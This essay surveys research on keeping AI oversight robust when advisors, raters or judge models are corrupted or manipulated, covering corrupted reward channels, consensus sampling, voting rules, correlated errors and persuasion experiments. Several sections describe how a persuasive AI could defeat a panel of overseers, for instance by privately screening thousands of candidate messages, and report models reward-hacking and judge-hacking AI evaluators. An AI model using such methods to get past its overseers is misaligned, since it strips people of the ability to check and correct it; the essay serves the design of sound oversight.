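One theorem covers the case in which an AI learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of each state from the reward that the agent observes there. A *corrupt* state is one that distorts the observation. Causes in the paper range from software bugs to a deceived or improperly influenced supervisor. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and shows the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there.

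Ordinary reinforcement learning can't detect this, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The robot's only evidence about the shower is what it observes there. It could distrust the sensor and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every pattern of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Limiting the corruption to two states doesn't fix this, because even an agent that treats rewards purely as evidence about the true reward can end up with nearly maximal regret. In an experiment on a small grid with one corrupt tile, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, got stuck on that tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009.

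*Decoupled* feedback can solve this problem by letting the agent receive reports about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, regardless of which state the report describes. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that its average regret per step falls to zero, if it can receive reports about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. The second condition is sufficient because at most q reports about a state are wrong, so the correct reports form a majority and all agree.

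Suppose q = 1, and the kitchen and the shower are each worth either 0 or 1. The pairs below give the kitchen's reward first.

| What the robot observes | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, 1 for the shower while in the shower | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) in both places | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) in the kitchen, (1, 1) in the shower | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| The same, plus a report of (1, 0) in the hallway | (1, 0) |

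The first row is ordinary reinforcement learning, where the robot can rule out only (1, 0), because that would mean both places were corrupt. In the second row, two matching reports must be correct for the same reason. In the third row, the reports conflict, so the robot knows that one place is corrupt but can't tell which. A third report breaks the tie, and three is the smallest whole number greater than 2q. The robot also learns that the shower is corrupt and can ignore any later reports it gets there.

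Applied to people instead of places, the theorem requires three advisors to withstand one corrupted member and five to withstand two, the same numbers as in the simple vote. One advisor known to be incorruptible would also be enough, without any others.

However, Everitt and colleagues think their assumption suits faulty sensors better than human misjudgment, which probably needs a different one. A broken sensor distorts everything the robot hears in the shower, while a clever argument for the bacterium may distort only judgments of the bacterium, but can do so wherever anyone reads it.

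The theorem also assumes that there are no traps, so the agent can get from any state to any other. The exploration policy in the full version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* relies on this, because it moves at random until it has collected all the reports. An agent that defers to advisors is designed for worlds where one wrong step can be fatal, so it couldn't learn this way.

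An agent that learns from a supervisor's actions faces a further difficulty, because it sees only what the supervisor does in the current state. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the agent may be misperceiving the supervisor's actions in one state. The agent can't tell whether the supervisor prefers that state or the state is corrupt, and no other state provides evidence either way. If the agent considers corruption less likely, it may stay in that state permanently.

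Where cross-checking isn't possible, the paper suggests *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the highest. On the grid, this raised the average true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77. If high rewards are plentiful and at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound also requires knowing a limit on how many states are corrupt.

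### Consensus sampling across AI models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a panel of AI models rather than people. The method targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an image or a well-disguised security hole in a program. An output that several models would have produced with similar probability is less likely to contain something that one of them planted.

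Each round picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. The procedure then looks up the probability that each model had of producing that output, and accepts it with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities),

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the procedure *abstains* and returns nothing.

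Suppose two of three models are safe and would each write a certain sabotaged program with probability one in a million, while the third would write it half the time. The procedure draws that program in about one round in six but, once it is drawn, accepts it with probability six in a million. Each round therefore returns it with probability one in a million, the same as a safe model alone. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The designers don't need to know which models are safe or be able to recognize an unsafe output.

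The risk bound holds even if the safe models are a minority. A separate guarantee limits how often the procedure abstains, and it requires both an honest majority and overlap between the safe models, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, on a scale where identical models score 1, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. That limit is 35 percent after ten rounds and 0.5 percent after fifty, but after fifty rounds the risk bound is fifty times the safe models' average risk. If s is 1, the procedure works like a veto rule, since one adversarial model can force it to abstain every time.

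In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used one image generator as two ordinary sources and added a third source that hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. The two ordinary sources overlapped perfectly because they were the same model, but independently trained language models may overlap very little, especially on long texts.

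The method also limits an adversary's influence over the outputs that get through. The unsafe models have no more influence than if the safe models had drawn R outputs and the adversary had picked one of them or forced an abstention. A manipulative model could at most choose the most persuasive of R messages that safe models might have written. But this limit applies to each prompt separately, and the influence can accumulate over many prompts.

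People can't stand in for the models, because nobody can state the probability that they would have produced a given output. Adam Kalai pointed out in a 2025 talk, also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, that a person can't look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem but make the method much less interesting. If five people each give a fixed answer and s is three, the procedure can return only an answer that at least three of them gave, so it amounts to a majority vote that sometimes abstains.

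*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for abstaining often, and shows that colluding models can weaken it by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. Its alternative never abstains, because it keeps the rejected outputs and eventually returns one of the best-supported. The proof still assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe. Always answering may be an improvement for a chatbot, but a divided panel should usually refuse an irreversible release, and abstaining has that effect.

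### When most of the sources are corrupt

A group can sometimes do without an honest majority if someone trustworthy checks a little of its work. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a manager who hires many people to rate a large collection of items. Only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. If α is below one half, the dishonest raters can copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle which items get which ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which group is honest.

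The manager therefore rates a few items personally. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a share α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α clusters of that size. When a quarter of the raters are reliable, for example, the manager has at most four clusters to compare with the personal ratings. The number of items the manager must rate doesn't grow with the size of the collection. The bound on each rater's workload grows as 1/α³, so halving the reliable share multiplies it by eight. The method also requires reliable raters to make independent errors. It allows a small loss in the average quality of the items selected, which is acceptable for assembling a dataset but not for a single decision that could cause permanent harm.

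Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about an AI that learns from several evaluators. If most of them favor the wrong action, an agent that learns to please them does badly by the true standard forever, and standard consensus methods also fail. They propose occasional checks against trusted facts or safety rules, after which the agent gives less weight to evaluators who disagreed. The biased evaluators' weight shrinks exponentially, as long as they do worse on the checks than the truthful ones. With four biased evaluators and one truthful one, if each check reduces the biased group's relative weight by about a tenth, some 60 checks bring it down to 1 percent.

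The condition is easy to meet when evaluators are biased about everything. But an advisor who judges every checkable question honestly, and fails only on the one proposal that contains an attack, would still have full weight when judging that proposal. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that strategic evaluators can't gain from such behavior, but the proof assumes that the checks give an unbiased estimate of the true reward.

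### Deferring and imitating designs assume one advisor

No published guarantee for an AI that defers to or imitates humans appears to cover several advisors when some are corrupted. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning assumes a single advisor, Plaut and colleagues assume a single mentor, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator copies a single demonstrator. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for corruption, but its advisor must avoid corruption as if the AI would start minimizing value as soon as it occurred. Kosoy considers this assumption much too strong, because by then the AI may have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

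Some related work does use several sources. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the advisors are programs that work on the same task, each with a different focus. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* and *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) deal with imperfect experts, a milder problem than corruption. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) looks for adversarial demonstrations and excludes them, but it uses a fixed dataset, so the learner cannot query an advisor. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses people who misreport their preferences to steer the result. Its algorithm takes a median across participants, and its guarantee improves as their number grows.

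An obvious first attempt is to replace Kosoy's advisor with a panel. Suppose at most two of five advisors are corrupted. Each advisor names an action, and the panel takes any action named by at least three of them. If there is no such action, it takes one known to be harmless. Every action that wins the vote then has the support of at least one uncorrupted advisor, so the panel never enters a trap.

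Kosoy's second condition, that the advisor sometimes acts well, becomes harder to meet. The corrupted members can withhold their support, so all three sound advisors must name the same good action. If each independently names that action 10 percent of the time, all three name it together 0.1 percent of the time. With three possible actions, Kosoy's bound on lost value becomes about three times as large, and the bound on delegations about 26 times as large.

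More seriously, the theorem assumes the advisor follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. But two corrupted members could change their votes from day to day, and an AI that learns about the world from the panel's choices might then draw false conclusions. A proof would have to rule that out.

### A limit on how many fail at once

All of these guarantees rest on a *bounded-corruption premise*, a limit on how many sources are corrupt at the same time. Everitt and colleagues call this limit q. For Kalai and colleagues it is the number of models not assumed to be safe, and for Steinhardt and colleagues it is the share of unreliable raters. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows an adversary to see each human label before deciding whether to flip it, but limits the total number of flips to C, which the learner knows in advance.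 Christiano derives a limit instead of fixing one, by assuming that agents fail independently, so that a draw of three is unlikely to include two adversaries.

An estimate of how many advisors are corrupted has to come from knowledge of the advisors and of whoever is trying to corrupt them, because the mathematics can't provide it. A panel of five that decides by majority vote is safe with two corrupted members and defenseless with three, and its votes look the same in both cases.

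Whether a low limit on the number of corrupted advisors is realistic depends on the kind of attack. Kalai and colleagues note that to defeat consensus sampling with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, an attacker must plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. But "universal" jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, often work on many models without such preparation. Similarly, two out of five human advisors may be a reasonable limit if an AI has to find a separate way to persuade each one, but a single message that persuades three of them would exceed that limit at once.

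## How one argument can defeat a whole panel

Christiano's reliability amplification depends on agents going wrong at different times, but an attack can make them all go wrong at once. Christiano imagines a clever argument that would convince one copy of Christiano to sabotage a shared project, and would convince all ten if ten copies were exposed to it.

Consulting several human advisors can help because an argument that persuades one may not persuade another. But people are alike in many ways, and even a modest overlap in what persuades them can cancel most of that benefit.

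### A message that works on everyone

A *common cause* is one factor, such as a shared bias or a single persuasive argument, that makes several advisors fail together. In the simplest model, the AI's message works on everyone with probability c, and otherwise each advisor fails independently with probability p. Each advisor then wrongly approves a harmful proposal with probability c + (1 − c)p. A panel of n advisors under a veto rule approves it with probability

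c + (1 − c) · pⁿ.

Suppose c is 5 percent and each advisor fails 10 percent of the time overall, which makes p about 5.3 percent. The false approval rates are then:

| Panel | Independent advisors | 5% chance that the message works on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| Majority of eleven | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Veto rule with five | 0.001% | 5.0% |

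Five advisors under a veto rule make one ten-thousandth as many false approvals as a lone advisor if their errors are independent, but half as many if the common cause is included. Adding more advisors barely helps, because even a thousand would all approve a message that works on everyone, so the rate can't fall below c. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure for a persuasive AI could be much lower or higher.

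The common cause also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence. Suppose each advisor mistakenly rejects 10 percent of good releases, independently of the others. If errors about harmful releases are also independent, five approvals favor the release by 59,049 to 1. With the common cause, they favor it by only about 12 to 1. That is too weak to justify a release if κ, the cost-weighted odds of harm, is above 12, as it would be for many irreversible releases.

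Four approvals and one objection are now much better evidence than five approvals. They favor the release by about 9,500 to 1, because a message that works on everyone would have won over the fifth advisor too. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) credits Shapley and Grofman with showing in 1984 that, under some patterns of correlation, a rule that lets extra votes count against a proposal can be more reliable than majority rule. The Sanhedrin's suspicion of unanimous convictions followed the same logic, which works only if dissent is hard to fake.

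Real messages probably vary in strength, rather than dividing neatly into those that work on everyone and those that work by luck. Suppose a message's strength is the chance that any one advisor falls for it, and that most messages are weak and a few are very strong. We can model this by setting each message's strength to a random number between 0 and 1, raised to the ninth power. The average strength is again 10 percent, and any two advisors fail together 5.3 percent of the time, exactly as in the first model. But all five fail together only 2.2 percent of the time, and the failure rate under a veto rule keeps falling as the panel grows. It falls slowly, reaching 0.1 percent only with 111 advisors, compared with three if they were independent. So two panels can have the same failure rate for any pair of advisors and still differ a lot in how often everyone fails.

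### Jury theorems for dependent voters

Preventing advisors from talking to each other does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. A government asks its economic advisors in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. They may all get it wrong because the public data make the banks look healthier than they are, because they all trust the same faulty theory, or even because the weather gives them all a headache. One advisor's mistake makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore more likely that the others are mistaken too.

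As Pivato recounts, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's theorem can survive this problem. The majority in a very large group still almost certainly finds the right answer if the average correlation between voters is small enough. A correlation of 0 means two voters' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules. The average correlation can be small enough even when voters influence one another through a social network, as long as the network isn't too densely connected. Someone who listens to ten neighbors may still be nearly independent of almost everyone else in a large country.

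An AI that sends the same message to every advisor creates a different pattern, in which the correlation between any two advisors stays the same however many join. In the example with a 5 percent common cause, that correlation is about 0.47. Kaniovski (2008) proves that positive correlation makes a jury of similar members less reliable, and that adding members can reduce its reliability further until the jury reaches a certain size.

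Ladha's 1993 theorem covers *exchangeable* voters, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probabilities. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that such voters behave as if they were all randomly assigned the same level of reliability and then voted independently at that level. Pivato notes that the shared level can represent a common source of information. Both models of persuasive messages above have this form, with the AI's message setting the level.

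Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that voters are independent once we hold all their common causes fixed. If we already know which argument the panel heard, we learn nothing more about Ben's reaction from Ana's. The second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *tendency to competence*, is that voters' chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, across different circumstances. For example, they must be 60 percent reliable at least as often as they are 40 percent reliable.

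Under these assumptions, larger groups make fewer mistakes than smaller ones but usually still make some. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer. In the example with messages of varying strength, the rate of false approvals under majority rule falls from 10 percent with one advisor to 8.2 percent with five. It can never fall below 7.4 percent, the share of messages strong enough to persuade more than half of all advisors.

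The tendency to competence is a reasonable assumption when nobody is choosing the evidence. But an AI that sends only its strongest messages would violate it, because advisors would be wrong more often than right. Adding advisors would then make the majority more likely to be wrong, as it does when an argument has an independent 60 percent chance of persuading each advisor.

The theorem also gives education a bigger role than Condorcet's version does. When there is a common cause, training advisors may help more than adding them. If teaching advisors to resist manipulation reduced c from 5 percent to 1 percent, the false approval rate under a veto rule would also fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, whereas adding a hundred advisors would leave it almost unchanged. Condorcet's version would leave little reason to train anybody, because it implies, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, that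 100,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time will reach the wrong majority verdict only about once in eight billion decisions.

### Searching for a message that persuades everyone

The discussion so far has assumed that chance decides which message the panel receives, but an AI could write many messages and send the most promising one, or learn during training which kinds win approval. *Selection pressure* is how strongly either process has filtered the AI's outputs for winning approval. Enough selection pressure can defeat a panel even if no two advisors share a weakness.

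Suppose each of five advisors falls for one message in ten, independently of the others. Then one message in 100,000 persuades all five. An AI that can predict their reactions and searches 100,000 candidates has about a 63 percent chance of finding such a message. This model is also only an illustration, but it is useful for comparing voting rules. The table shows how many candidates the AI needs to search under each rule for about the same chance of success. The last column assumes that one message in 10,000 works on everyone.

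| Panel | Candidates needed | Candidates needed with a few universal messages |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of five | 117 | 115 |
| Four approvals out of five | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Veto rule with five | 100,000 | 9,100 |
| Veto rule with ten | 10 billion | 10,000 |

A majority rule offers little protection here, because about one message in 117 persuades at least three of the five advisors. A veto rule does much better, but universal messages, which persuade every advisor, limit its benefit. If one message in 10,000 is universal, going from five advisors to ten lengthens the AI's search for a successful message by only about a tenth.

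We can also measure the search in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Under a veto rule, an advisor who independently falls for a share p of messages adds log₂(1/p) bits. If p is 10 percent, each advisor adds 3.3 bits and five add 16.6. When advisors share weaknesses, each later advisor adds less. In the earlier example with a 5 percent common cause, the first advisor adds 3.3 bits, the second adds 0.9, and the other three together add less than 0.1.

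The figure of log₂(1/p) is therefore a maximum unless advisors' weaknesses are negatively correlated. If the flattery that wins over Ana tends to annoy Ben, the two are harder to fool together than two advisors whose weaknesses are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such negative correlation as rare but interesting.

The figure of 100,000 is also a maximum because it assumes blind search. If an AI can write a separate passage for each advisor without putting off the others, it needs only about ten candidates for each passage, or fifty in total. Advisors who all read the same long document may therefore be easier to persuade than multiplying their error rates suggests.

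A careful person may fail far less than 10 percent of the time, though. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions contain no attack that works on a thoughtful, well-briefed overseer, but pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. If one message in 100 million worked on such a person, only one in 10¹⁶ would work on both that person and a second, independent advisor. Adding more people would then matter less than making sure that no message works on all of them. Christiano also expects that selecting questions a little, instead of sampling them at random, would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often.

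Some experiments with AI judges suggest that even mild selection can matter. *Best-of-n* selection means generating n candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that choosing among ten candidates was enough in some cases to produce *judge hacking*, in which the AI wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Choosing among ten candidates amounts to 3.3 bits of search, the same amount needed to defeat one advisor with a 10 percent failure rate.

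An AI can apply much more selection pressure without intending to deceive anyone. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a language model on mathematics tasks with rewards from another model acting as judge. Convincing the judge was often easier than solving the problem, and the rewards rose steadily as the model learned to exploit the judge. Training was in effect a search for answers the judge would approve. If a panel supplied the rewards instead, training would favor any style of argument that persuaded enough of its members.

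### Errors that an AI can and cannot search for

The search model assumes the AI can predict which messages will work. Suppose five advisors each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing because they are tired or skip a page, whatever the message contains. Every message then has the same 0.001 percent chance of persuading all five. The AI gains nothing by choosing among 100,000 candidates, because it has to choose before the errors happen.

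Errors that depend on wording are different, because an AI with a good model of the advisors can test all 100,000 messages privately and submit only one. The panel can't tell how many others the AI tested. Without such a model, the AI would need to test the messages on the real advisors, who would probably notice the first few hundred attempts.

The AI's predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it recognizes every message that would persuade a given advisor, but also wrongly flags a tenth of those that wouldn't. If its errors about different advisors are independent, it will flag about one message in 4,000 as persuasive to all five. Such a message has a 4 percent chance of persuading them all, which is 4,000 times the chance for a random message. An AI with an unreliable predictor can therefore turn a negligible risk into a serious one by privately testing a few thousand messages.

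*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* varies selection pressure directly in a toy setting. In consultancy, a single AI advises a judge. When the judge couldn't adapt, its accuracy fell as the consultant became more capable. Accuracy stayed level under debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, but debate barely outperformed a simpler method that combined the same judge's verdicts on randomly masked versions of the input. This gives panels some support, because varying what the judge saw seems to have made its mistakes harder to exploit. However, the judge was a program looking at images, so the result may not carry over to people reading arguments.

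The same problem arises for a judge with an excellent record. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a person who answers all but a small share of ordinary questions correctly. Skilled debaters might steer the discussion towards unusual questions, most of which the person would get wrong. Someone who errs on one ordinary question in a thousand during testing could therefore err on most of the questions that a trained AI chooses to ask.

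UK AISI proposes a defense that doesn't require more judges. One debater tries to establish a claim, and the other may overrule the human's answers on up to a share ε of questions. With unlimited reasoning ability, the first debater can win only if there is an argument that holds no matter which answers are wrong, up to that share. A reader objected that the second debater could overrule the few answers that matter to the claim, which might make even true claims impossible to establish. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. The reply was that larger and better-resourced teams could check some answers. Failing that, designers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by how many overruled answers the system can tolerate while still making useful progress, which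 may not be enough for safety.

### Whether a diverse panel would help

If advisors share weaknesses, the natural remedy is to choose ones who have little in common. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds for diverse juries in AI debate, where a single judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They also predict that majority voting will not correct a bias the jurors share, however large the jury.

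The search model supports this argument up to a point. If five advisors all fall for the same messages, one message in ten persuades the whole panel. That drops to one in a thousand if they belong to three groups with unrelated weaknesses, and to one in 100,000 if all five have unrelated weaknesses. Under a veto rule, a less reliable advisor may even be worth accepting for the sake of variety. Adding a second advisor who errs twice as often as Ana, but for unrelated reasons, makes the AI search through five times as many messages, while adding one with exactly Ana's weaknesses gives no extra protection.

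Under majority rule, a panel can include varied advisors and gain nothing from them. Suppose each member of a panel of nine errs 10 percent of the time. Five are biologists from the same laboratory who always make the same mistakes, and the other four err independently. The biologists form a majority, so the panel errs as often as one biologist alone. If the five biologists share a single vote, the panel's error rate falls to 0.86 percent. Pivato credits a 1986 paper by Owen with the general argument that voting through subgroups, as in an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct vote when members of each subgroup are correlated. But designers need to know which advisors share a weakness, and advisors who are vulnerable to the same attack may have little in common in profession or background.

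How much a diverse panel helps also depends on which weakness the AI exploits. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 research agenda for The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists several causes of systematic human error, including prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases. People's prior beliefs vary widely, so a diverse panel should help against an argument that appeals to one set of them. Everyone has limited attention, so diversity may do little against a proposal too long and technical for anyone to check. The agenda treats pooling several people's judgments as an open research question.

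Experimental evidence on juries is limited. Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical AI judges preserved their shared errors and that larger panels didn't help, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for assigned statements, so the results measure average performance rather than resistance to an AI that looks for the claims its judges handle worst. Choosing different AI models doesn't guarantee variety. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries drawn from several model families still did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

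Even very different people may depend on the same information. Pivato describes a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that a crowd, however large, can't be more reliable than the small set of sources all its members rely on. If all five advisors learn about the bacterium from the AI's own report, a false toxicity figure could mislead both a skeptical biologist and a trusting engineer. One advisor who orders a separate laboratory test may add more protection than five more advisors who read the same report.

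## Measured overlap in evaluators' errors, and attempts to reduce it

How much better five advisors are than one depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this directly for computer programs and AI models, but the evidence for people facing a persuasive AI is much less direct.

### The effective number of advisors

The *effective number of advisors* is how many fully independent advisors would carry as much information as the actual, correlated panel. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. If n advisors are about equally reliable, and the correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ, then

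n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula is based on how much averaging reduces chance error. If advisors' errors are independent, the variance of the panel's average is one advisor's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each advisor's error tends to come with similar errors from the other n − 1. The effective number is the size of an independent panel whose average would have the same variance.

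As the panel grows, the effective number of advisors approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, five advisors are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 6.9, and no panel is equivalent to more than ten. In the earlier example of a message with a 5 percent chance of working on everyone, ρ was about 0.47, so five advisors are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and the ceiling is 2.1.

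The formula suits majority votes better than vetoes. Five advisors are also worth 1.7 in the earlier example where messages vary smoothly in strength, because the correlation is the same. But all five fail together less than half as often in that example, so we need to know how often the whole panel fails at once to judge a veto rule.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long tried to make errors independent by having people work separately. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

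Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some of these shared failures involved programs from both universities.

The student programmers made mistakes in the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder, not because they had copied from each other. Advisors who never speak to each other could likewise fail on the same hard questions.

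### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of AI judges was worth. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6.

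The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than its best member. Kohli also simulated nine judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, allowing for differences in question difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of inference questions and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers to a request.

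| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (comparing answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, but identifying that judge required the correct answers.

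Better ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any task. A third method, which weighted judges using the correlations between them, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

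Rewording the question made almost no difference either. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the panel to 1.94 effective votes and its accuracy to 69.2 percent.

Choosing models from different companies also helped little. Models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes.

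Requiring unanimity led to fewer wrong decisions than majority voting. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of them. A panel that acted only when unanimous would therefore have acted wrongly on 2.9 percent of all questions, compared with 28 percent for a majority, but it would not have acted on 681 questions. The unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent.

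*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, suggests that this panel was not unusual. It tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

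Better AI judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent, so when the majority was wrong, some model usually had the right answer. Giving each model a veto would at least stop the panel from acting in those cases.

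### Human raters

Human evaluators' errors seem to overlap less. On the three inference tasks, Kohli estimated that human panels were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes. For each question, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of a hundred and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so these estimates do not come from following particular people across many questions.

The human panel therefore had ten members, while the AI panel had nine. By the formula, nine human raters would be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, still well above the models' 2.2 to 2.5. The formula also implies that human panels, however large, would not exceed about 12, 8 and 6 votes.

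This comparison probably makes people look better than they are. The most common human answer counted as correct, so a misreading shared by most people was scored as right and the proper reading as wrong. The method therefore cannot detect errors that most people share, which are the errors that would defeat a panel of advisors. It also cannot show whether two particular raters tend to make the same mistakes, because the labels were not tied to individuals. Finally, nobody was trying to mislead these raters, as a manipulative AI would.

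### What persuades different people

Large persuasion experiments come closer to the situation of an advisor facing an AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some models received information about the participant, such as their initial view and reasons for it, or had been trained on such information. This personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and never more than one point.

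Facts, or apparent facts, mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to supply information moved them by 10.6. The extra information was often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

This suggests that an AI could try much the same long series of claims on every advisor. However, personalization may have had little effect only because these models used personal information poorly. A better persuader might find weaknesses specific to Ana or Ben.

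Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a simple form of selection pressure. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least twelve candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidates were too similar to leave much choice. Both gains were much smaller than an AI with perfect knowledge of its audience could achieve.

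*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an even less favorable result for tailoring. In a fictional scenario, 407 people interacted with an AI assistant that argued against expert recommendations. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did not adapt to the user.

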